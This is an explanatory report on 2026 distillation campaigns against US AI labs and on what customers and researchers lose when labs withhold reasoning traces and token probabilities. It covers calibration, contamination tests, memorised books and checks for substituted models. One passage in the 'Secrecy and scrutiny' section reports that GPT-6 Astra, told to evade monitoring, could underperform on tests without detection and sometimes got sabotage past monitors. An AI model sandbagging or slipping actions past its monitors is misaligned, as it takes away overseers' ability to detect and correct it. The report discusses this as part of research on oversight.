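Three US companies made such accusations in February 2026. Google said a campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests and called it theft of intellectual property, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, the law and policy journal Just Security reported. OpenAI also made a competitive complaint, quoted in the trade publication Computer Weekly, about efforts to "free-ride" on the work of US labs.

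Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the fullest figures. It accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI made further accusations later that year.

| Disclosed | By | Attributed to | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
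| February 2026 | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges, 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | People working on behalf of Moonshot AI, for a "core cluster" | About 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July |

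The three companies wanted different things from Claude. DeepSeek sought reasoning, grades it could use in training for answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions. Moonshot sought coding, data analysis, vision and the ability to operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax, which accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, focused on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

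Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these attributions, based on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. It did not publish the underlying records.

The two counts for Alibaba can't be added together because they overlap in time. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that, at the peak, Claude received nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, far more than a person would type. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' conversations through Claude and trained on its answers.

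OpenAI's figures for the campaign it reported are smaller, but they measure something different. On 24 and 25 July 2026, it saw 16,000 requests that fitted a pattern of trying to extract reasoning, from about 4,000 users. OpenAI did not say how many succeeded, but it said that nobody had broken its encryption or entered a database. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company published no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons".

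### The US government's account and China's reply

The US government supports the labs. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a White House memo in April 2026 accused China of a deliberate campaign that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

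Some details in the advisory don't fit together. It alleges that DeepSeek distilled US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but its list of those models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then the period is wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download. These problems make the advisory a poor guide to which models were distilled from which, though they don't show that the central accusation is false.

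China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September. It said they had no basis in fact or law and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China also warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. The ministry is right about the technique, but its response does not address the charge of using fraudulent accounts.

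The accused companies have said less. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's September figures. DeepSeek addressed an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, when it published a paper on R1 in *Nature*. Its researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained text from those models.

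It is much harder to establish how much of the quality of Chinese models comes from distillation. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a US policy group, accepts that Chinese companies have made real engineering advances and that benchmark scores cannot separate these from the effects of distillation. It also cautions that the exchange counts come from the providers themselves. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged", so a large number of exchanges doesn't necessarily make a model much more capable.

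The labs also have a political interest in the question. Anthropic argues that distillation makes US controls on chip exports look less effective than they are, and OpenAI supports stricter controls and sanctions on foreign companies that extract US models' abilities. This interest makes independent checks of the labs' figures more valuable, though it isn't evidence that the figures are wrong.

### What a student learns from hidden reasoning

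Anthropic and OpenAI describe distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. A student model can learn a dangerous skill from its teacher without learning to refuse dangerous requests. For example, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, distilled the hacking abilities of leading US models.

If this is the danger, hiding the traces should reduce what a student model learns. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports a test of this. A model of GPT-6 Astra's class carried out programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on the full reasoning traces and the other on the summaries that users see. Both copies then had a little reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表*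 (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the scores on two security tests.

| Test | Stage and reasoning limit | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning, about 520,000 tokens | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After, about 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After, about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
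| SEC-bench Pro | Before, about 520,000 tokens | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After, about 520,000 tokens | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on full traces did clearly better on both tests when it had plenty of tokens to reason with. When it had few, it did worse on ExploitBench, possibly because it had learned to reason at length and ran out.

Anthropic found a similar gap in programming, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A student model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

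These results support the labs' claim that traces are valuable to a rival, but they also suggest that showing only summaries protects just part of that value. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning took the student trained on summaries from almost nothing to 30.6% and narrowed the gap from 11.8 points to 7.8. A rival that can afford such training can therefore recover some of what it loses when a lab hides the traces.

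The labs have also made their models' reasoning traces harder to get. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original defences and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra's. Anthropic estimates that its measures have cut the data distillers obtain by 90% to 99%.

These restrictions also hurt ordinary customers. On GPT-6.2, if a developer's program edits or shortens an earlier part of a conversation, the API discards the reasoning that followed. The model may then have to solve the problem again, which takes longer, costs more and can produce a worse answer. Anthropic says its filter blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but the company charges for blocked requests. OpenAI did not publish a comparable error rate.

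Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. This suggests that its concern is sincere, but the motive could be safety, commercial interest, or both, because a company worried only about market share would also have reason to turn away a customer building a cheaper rival.

### What logprobs would add

The student experiments tested reasoning traces, not token probabilities. Token probabilities can also help a student, because they show what else the teacher might have written.

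In the earlier example, the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.705, "Sydney" 0.259 and "Melbourne" 0.035. Suppose the student currently gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Training moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the gap between the target and the student's probability. The target is the teacher's list if the student trains on full probabilities, but if it trains on sampled text, the target is 1 for the token the teacher drew and 0 for every other token.

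| Token | Push on the student from full probabilities | Push if the teacher drew "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | +0.205 | −0.5 |
| Sydney | −0.141 | +0.6 |
| Melbourne | −0.065 | −0.1 |

About three times in ten, the teacher draws "Sydney" or "Melbourne", and the text pushes the student away from the right answer. Over many draws, the pushes average out to those in the middle column, so the student eventually learns the same thing from text, but it needs far more of it. Estimating Canberra's probability to within about one percentage point would take around 2,000 draws, whereas a single response with logprobs gives it exactly.

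Logprobs help a student model most where several next tokens are plausible. If the teacher assigns 99% probability to one token, a single sample gives the student almost as much information as the full list of probabilities.

An API returns at most a few of the probabilities, and experiments suggest that a short list still helps in training a student model, but less than the full list. In 2024, Peng and colleagues trained a 1.9-billion-parameter student on the probabilities of at most the 100 most likely tokens at each position from a larger model, GLM-4-9B. It beat a student trained on the same text without the teacher's probabilities by less than 2% on average. An OpenAI customer would get only 5 or 20 tokens at each position.

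Cutting the list short also distorts the probabilities. If the student in the example sees only the top two tokens, rescaled to add up to 1, it learns that Canberra has a probability of 0.731 and that Melbourne is impossible. Anshumann and colleagues showed in 2025 that students trained on such lists perform worse and are less well calibrated than those trained on the full probabilities. Storing a random sample of tokens instead gave results close to those from the full probabilities, but a closed API returns only the most likely tokens.

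Rivals would also have trouble training a student model on OpenAI's token probabilities, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot divide text into tokens differently from OpenAI. One of OpenAI's tokens may have no direct counterpart in the student's vocabulary. Training on plain text avoids this problem.

The largest known campaigns did not use logprobs. Anthropic has never offered them, so the exchanges it reported could not have included them. A post on HPE Community, a technology company's forum, also describes the campaigns against Anthropic as text-only. OpenAI's September case concerned reasoning traces.

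The joint advisory is less conclusive, because several of the models it lists, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did return logprobs in 2025, and a distiller could have collected them. However, the agencies say DeepSeek extracted capabilities such as legal work, question answering and creative writing, all of which a student model can learn from text.

Removing logprobs would therefore not have stopped the campaigns the labs have described in most detail, though it could make future ones less efficient. OpenAI doesn't seem to consider logprobs very dangerous in themselves, since it kept offering them with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 long after it accused DeepSeek. It may be more concerned about its strongest models.

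The 2024 restriction on combining logprobs with logit bias has a known cause. It followed research that used the combination to extract a model's last layer.

### Engineering explanations

Logprobs are harder to interpret for reasoning models. The probability of each token in the answer depends on the reasoning trace before it, which the customer can't see. If the trace concludes with Canberra, the answer may show a probability near 100% for it, even if the trace could easily have reached a different answer. A provider might reasonably consider that number misleading.

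It might also worry that logprobs would leak part of the trace. Researchers have used logprobs to work out hidden prompts, and a hidden trace is likewise text that the model reads before it answers. OpenAI apparently offers logprobs for GPT-6 only when reasoning is off, which fits both explanations.

But a model that reasons before it answers can still return logprobs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and the preview of Gemini 3 Pro did for months before Google turned them off. Google must have had some other reason for turning them off.

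Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, is also a weak explanation for withholding token probabilities. In the standard version, the large model computes its own probabilities for the drafted tokens, so the provider already has them. Returning them does take extra time, and for a while vLLM, a widely used program for running models, left them out by default when using speculative decoding.

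Text watermarks might give labs a reason to withhold token probabilities. Some watermarks slightly favour certain tokens according to a secret key, and detailed probabilities could help someone detect the pattern or remove it. But Google began watermarking text in its Gemini app in 2024 and still launched logprobs on Vertex AI the next year. Claude already lacked logprobs before Anthropic had a watermark, so the watermark can't explain their absence.

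Support costs are a more plausible reason. The unexplained server errors with GPT-5.2's logprobs suggest that the feature needed maintenance, and a provider might decide that too few customers used it to justify the work. OpenAI gave a similar reason for retiring its old raw-completion models, saying it wanted to free computing capacity, but this explanation is still a guess for logprobs.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

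Critics argue that the same secrecy shields the labs from scrutiny. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI told The Verge that outsiders could not judge where it was safe to use the model without knowing what data it was trained on. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them when a model works on its own for long periods. A reasoning trace isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that the model has stopped following instructions. Without it, O'Shei argues, a customer may notice only after the model has done damage.

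The labs answer that they do this monitoring themselves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the company monitors full traces when it uses the model internally, and has added a similar system for all external use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI's argument from 2024 also still has some force. If customers could read every trace, the company would be under pressure to train the model to produce traces that look acceptable, and the traces would then reveal less about what the model was doing.

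That argument is a stronger reason to withhold raw traces from the general public than from researchers who agree to protect them. A few such researchers would create little pressure to tidy up the traces and little risk of distillation. The case for withholding logprobs and parameter counts is also weaker for these researchers, since a company could share both in confidence.

Outside checks are becoming more necessary, according to OpenAI's own evidence. The company found that GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes in its traces better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got acts of sabotage past OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI reported this voluntarily, and it also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its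 predecessor. Customers who see only summaries can't verify these findings.

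## What can no longer be measured without token probabilities?

When a model doesn't return token probabilities, outsiders lose the direct way to measure its confidence, test whether a text was in its training data, and calculate the probability it assigns to sentences other people wrote. They can partly compensate by asking the model the same question many times or asking it to state its confidence. Neither method can calculate the probability of a long passage, and tests for training data were often unreliable even with token probabilities.

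### Confidence

*Calibration* is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being very accurate, for example if it is right 60% of the time and always gives its answers a probability of 60%.

Researchers usually report the *expected calibration error*. They sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 90% and gets 48 of them (80%) right. It gives another 40 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps are 10 and 0 points, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

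OpenAI used the probabilities of the answer letters A, B, C and D to measure GPT-4's calibration and found that post-training had worsened it, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Outsiders can't get those probabilities from GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

Researchers have published such measurements for older models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its answers with a similar probability. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an error of 21.2% for GPT-4o, which its method cut to 7.0% using a small open-weight base model.

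*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the damage to calibration. If a base model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, it could predict its training text better by lowering that confidence, so pretraining tends to remove such errors. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not correct overconfidence in the same way.

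They tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. The base version of one Mistral model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a third version, which developers had trained further on people's preferences.

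Nakkiran and colleagues did this without reading logprobs. They drew 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. For open-ended questions, this measure is better than a token's logprob because it counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. Outsiders could apply it to a closed lab's flagship model, though 50 responses leave a standard error of about 7 percentage points when the true share is 50%. They would also have to pay for 50 reasoning traces per question.

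Reasoning also makes the result harder to interpret. On maths problems, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of their responses.

### The cost of repeated sampling

Sampling is cheap for likely answers and very expensive for unlikely ones. If a token has probability p and a tester draws n samples, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). To bring that error down to a fraction r of p, the tester needs

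n = (1 − p) / (p × r²)

For a probability of 0.01 and an error of 10%, this gives 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 9,900 samples. Even then, the estimate will be off by more than 10% about one time in three.

| Probability | Logprob | Samples for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 100 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 900 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 99,900 |

The probability of a whole passage is too small to estimate by sampling. A 100-token passage with an average logprob of −2 per token has a total logprob of −200, which is a probability of about 1 in 10^87. A tester who had drawn a trillion samples a second since the Big Bang would have about 4 × 10^29 samples, and almost certainly none of them would be the passage.

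The tester could instead estimate each token's probability separately, by supplying the passage up to that point and repeatedly sampling the next token. If every token had a logprob of −2, this would take about 640 samples at each position, or 64,000 in all. Logprobs vary in real passages, and a single token with a logprob of −10 would take 2.2 million samples. The method also needs raw completion or prefill, which the newest Claude models reject, and it can't measure the probability of tokens that a top_p setting excludes.

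### Benchmarks in the training data

A high benchmark score means less if the model trained on the questions, a problem known as *contamination*. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data, and left that benchmark out of its reported results. Outsiders know this only because OpenAI disclosed it in the GPT-4 report. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) describes contamination as hardest to study in closed models because their developers don't disclose the training data.

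Outsiders who cannot search the data can look for signs in the model's probabilities. A model tends to give a higher probability to text it trained on, so *membership inference* tests score a supplied text and flag it if the model predicts it unusually well. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) compared five of them in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*

| Test | How it scores the text |
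|---|---|
| Loss | The average logprob of its tokens, with the sign reversed |
| Reference model | The loss minus another model's loss, to allow for text that any model would find easy |
| Compression | The loss divided by the text's compressed size, for the same reason |
| Neighbourhood | The loss compared with that of slightly altered copies |
| Min-k% | The average over only the least likely tokens, since unfamiliar text tends to contain a few very surprising ones |

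All five need log probabilities for text the user supplies. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that every earlier test of this kind for language models required at least some access to probabilities.

Even with full access, the tests barely beat chance on most sources. Duan and colleagues ran them on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and measured how often a test ranked a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing would score 0.5. No test scored above 0.6 on any source except GitHub code, where the best result was about 0.72. On Wikipedia, the loss test scored 0.516 for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

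Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. Developers usually train a model on each text only about once, within a very large dataset, so a single text leaves little trace. Seen and unseen texts also overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia samples also appeared in the training data. Some earlier successes came from a flawed comparison, in which the unseen texts were newer than the training texts and the tests could detect the difference in period.

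Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) replied in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the tests do work when researchers pool many documents, since weak signals add up. Stronger tests exist for single texts, but they usually require training many comparison models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this for models of up to 1 billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Outsiders could hardly do it for GPT-6 Astra, because they don't know its architecture or data.

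*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tried three tests that pool evidence across a benchmark's questions to judge whether a model trained on it. Across 25 open models, only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. One test compares the benchmark with similar text that the model has definitely not seen. It was right in 28 of 32 cases when such text was available, but auditors often lack it, and a poor match can cause false alarms. Another test checks whether showing the model one example from a dataset makes it worse at predicting the next. It flagged all 32 datasets, although the models had trained on only half of them.

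Outsiders have therefore lost a weak test for contamination in closed models. They can still write new questions of the same style and difficulty and see whether the model's score falls. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) cites GSM1k, a set of new problems that matches the GSM8K maths benchmark in style and difficulty. This method needs only the model's text output, though a lower score could also mean that the new questions are harder than intended. New questions also don't stay new for long, because a system can acquire a benchmark on the day of its release, as *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out. The same paper adds that no detection method can prove a model free of contamination.

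### Memorised books

Token probabilities are much better at revealing text that a model has memorised word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the other 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters through each book.

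They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token over 50 tokens. Ordinary text almost never reaches that level. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the researchers could reproduce nearly the whole book from its first few words.

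Each passage took one run of the model and no sampling. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 such passages. To have a 95% chance of seeing a continuation with a probability of 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts per passage, or 81 million for the book. At 50 tokens per attempt and Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, the test would cost about $162,000. Testing fewer overlapping passages would cost much less, and Cooper and colleagues note that a single attempt can often produce a nearly exact copy of such a passage. But the tester would still need a model that continues the text instead of discussing it or refusing.

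The result matters in copyright cases because a model that has memorised a book might itself count as an infringing copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) examines that question using the same team's tests of open-weight models without chat training. A closed model's reproduction of a long, distinctive passage on request is strong evidence of memorisation, but a refusal is almost no evidence either way.

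### Surprisal and sentence pairs

Linguists and psychologists use *surprisal*, which is the logprob with its sign reversed. In the earlier example, "Canberra" has a surprisal of 0.35 and "Melbourne" 3.35. Psychologists compare surprisal with the time people take to read each word. Linguists use it to test a model's grammar with *minimal pairs*, two sentences that differ in one detail, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. BLiMP, a widely used set, has 67,000 pairs.

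Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) describe a similar test of physical knowledge in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* In the test, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something, and the researcher checks whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". Both words may be unlikely, so a list of the top five or even 20 tokens might not include either.

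Researchers can ask a chat model which sentence is better, but this tests its ability to answer questions about language. Michaelov and colleagues warn that this format favours larger models with more fine-tuning, so it could make closed models look better than they are. They know of no closed model since GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' early model Jurassic-1 that returns probabilities for tokens the user chooses.

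Many researchers now avoid closed models for this work:

- **Reading research:** *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) compares eye-tracking data with surprisal at different layers of downloadable models. Even full logprobs from an API would not be enough for this, because they come only from the last layer.
- **Readability:** *Glitter* (2026), a tool that highlights surprising words in administrative texts, uses GPT-2, a model from 2019. Its developers write that OpenAI and Google do not return token probabilities. This is too broad, since some of their models return them for generated text, but the tool needs them for supplied text.
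- **AI agents:** Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, score how strongly open-weight models favour a given action as the evidence changes. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini they had to use a forced choice instead, and it separated high from low scores only for GPT-4o mini.

*SiPaKosa* (2026), a study of Buddhist texts in Sinhala and Pali, reports exact perplexities for four GPT models, the newest from the GPT-4o generation. According to the paper, the API returned logprobs for each input token, but OpenAI's chat API returns them only for the output. The published figures may therefore measure how predictable the models' own replies were, and they are hard to compare with those for open-weight models. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for close reading of model outputs, avoids this problem by analyzing probabilities only for generated text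 from models that return logprobs.

### Grading with logprobs

Developers often use one model to grade another's work, and logprobs make the grades finer. Suppose a grader gives a summary a 3 with probability 0.1, a 4 with 0.6 and a 5 with 0.3. The text shows only one rating, most likely a 4, while the weighted average is 4.2. *G-Eval*, a well-known grading method from 2023, uses this average to separate summaries that would otherwise get the same mark. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* applies the same idea to classification, using the surprisal of every rating on a scale to find the most probable rating and how uncertain the model is.

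Gulati and Wunder studied a simpler grader that answers YES or NO to whether a solution is correct. They used the probability of YES to decide which answers a person should check, and tested this on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A classifier trained on the models' internal values did even better, catching 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors when people could check only 5% of the answers. Anyone limited to an API with logprobs would therefore still lack useful information.

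### Confidence stated in words

Customers can also ask a model how confident it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, this stated confidence could be better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. Asking for several possible answers first and then rescaling the stated confidence worked best, often cutting the calibration error by more than half. Later studies found that stated confidence was too high and clustered on round numbers, so the usual advice for grading was to prefer logprobs.

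Hsiao argues that this advice is out of date for recent models. The study's graders judged whether a statement was true of a text, such as whether a summary was relevant, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao extended a basic prompt with a warning that the grader had "been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and an instruction to argue for both answers before choosing.

Hsiao compared stated confidence with G-Eval on four OpenAI models, using summaries that experts had rated for consistency, coherence and relevance. The experts agreed most about consistency and least about relevance, so Hsiao could check how much each method worsened as the task became more subjective. G-Eval worsened less on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while stated confidence worsened less on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Stated confidence also agreed more closely with the experts in each new generation, whereas G-Eval's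 agreement went up and down.

A separate test measured the effect of the two additions to the prompt. The graders checked 2,700 claims against source texts. The table shows the calibration error and the change in *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false claims.

| Model | Calibration error, basic prompt | Calibration error, full prompt | Change in balanced accuracy (points) |
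|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% | −1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.4% | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 7.6% | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% | −0.3 |

The full prompt reduced the calibration error on every model. Of the changes in accuracy shown, only GPT-4.1's was statistically significant. Among all ten models in this test, the five older ones lost an average of 1.8 points of accuracy and the five newer ones gained an average of 0.7.

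These calibration figures compare two ways of asking for confidence, so they do not show that stated confidence is better calibrated than logprobs. They also show that the newer GPT models were worse calibrated than the older ones with the full prompt (7.6% and 9.1%, against 4.1% and 4.4%). Hsiao's case for newer models is based on agreement with human ratings and on keeping their accuracy.

The comparison with logprobs covers only four models, all from one company, which is the study's most serious limit. Hsiao could not run it on Claude or on the newest Gemini model in the study, and it does not cover GPT-6. The maximum number of alternative tokens also fell from 20 to five between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, the same two models between which stated confidence overtook G-Eval. G-Eval needs the probabilities of all the ratings, so the shorter list may have put it at a disadvantage. The study also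 excludes tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding.

For grading summaries and checking claims, asking a model to state its confidence looks like a practical replacement for token probabilities, and it works on models that never returned them. Michaelov and colleagues object that a model cannot directly access its own token probabilities, so the confidence it states may not match them. Hsiao cites research on open-weight models suggesting that stated confidence can contain information that token probabilities lack. That could help with grading, but it does not help a linguist or a copyright expert who needs the probability of a particular sentence.

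## Can customers tell which model they are being served?

Customers can often detect that a reseller has swapped one model for another, using only the text it returns and a few cents' worth of requests. Smaller changes are much harder to detect without logprobs. Identifying a model requires a genuine copy for comparison, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed. Outsiders can therefore compare a reseller's answers with the developer's, but have mainly the developer's own past answers to check the developer against.

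### How a model changes behind its name

A customer requests a model by name, but the provider's software decides which model answers. Providers sometimes disclose that they are substituting another model. DeepSeek said that from 14 September 2026 it would send every request for its V4 Pro model to the smaller and cheaper V4.1 Flash, according to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026). Programs that request V4 Pro would keep working, so their owners might not notice the change. Anthropic passes some sensitive requests for Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (商傳媒, 2026).

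A provider may make other changes without notice, such as *quantizing* a model (storing its weights less precisely to save memory), updating its weights, or adding hidden instructions. Resellers have the strongest motive to cheat, since they can charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers, which attract researchers who can't afford the official service or live where the labs don't sell it. The study found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. It tested 24 endpoints from three of them, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions on a medical benchmark correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through the resellers.

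The drop in medical accuracy is stronger evidence than the 11 failures. The identity check apparently relied on LLMmap, a tool that recognises models by their answers to set questions. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine endpoints, although they were comparing it with their own method and may have set it up differently from the identity check.

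### Comparing samples of text

A model's answers vary from one request to the next, so a single unusual answer proves little. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) therefore compare sets of answers from two endpoints. In their main experiments, they used 25 prompts and collected an average of ten continuations of each prompt from each endpoint. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. If the endpoints run the same model, two answers from different endpoints should match at as many positions, on average, as two answers from the same endpoint.

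Suppose the original model completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra with probability 0.705, Sydney with 0.259 and Melbourne with 0.035, while a substitute's probabilities for the same cities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Pair of answers | How often they match |
|---|---|
| Both from the original | 56.5% |
| Both from the substitute | 42.0% |
| One from each | 46.0% |

Pairs from the same model match 49.3% of the time on average, and mixed pairs 46.0%. If the models were identical, there would be no gap on average. To check whether a gap is due to luck, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets differ by at least as much.

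Gao and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. At that setting, its median detection rate was 77.4% for quantized and watermarked versions of five open-weight models. It was much worse at detecting weights stored in 16 bits instead of 32. It always detected a swap to a different model, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

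In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, including all four from Perplexity. One of Perplexity's models was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost $1 or less. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that would affect the answers. One of those two, Together AI, passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclosed that Liang had co-founded Together AI and said they had not shared the results with any of the companies before publication.

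### Comparing logprobs

Chauvin and colleagues developed a far more sensitive test for the minority of endpoints that return logprobs. They send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the logprobs of the most likely tokens. They do this several times and average each token's logprob to smooth out small fluctuations. Later, they repeat the process and measure the average difference between the two sets. As in the text test, they use shuffling to check whether the difference could be due to chance.

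Logprobs can reveal small changes in a model that are hard to detect from its text alone. If Sydney's logprob falls from −1.35 to −1.45, a few requests may be enough to show it. The same change lowers Sydney's share of the text answers from 25.9% to 23.5%, and a tester would need roughly 5,000 answers from each version to detect that reliably.

To compare tests, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. The score below is the chance that a test rates an altered model more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

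| Test | Score | Cost of hourly requests for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
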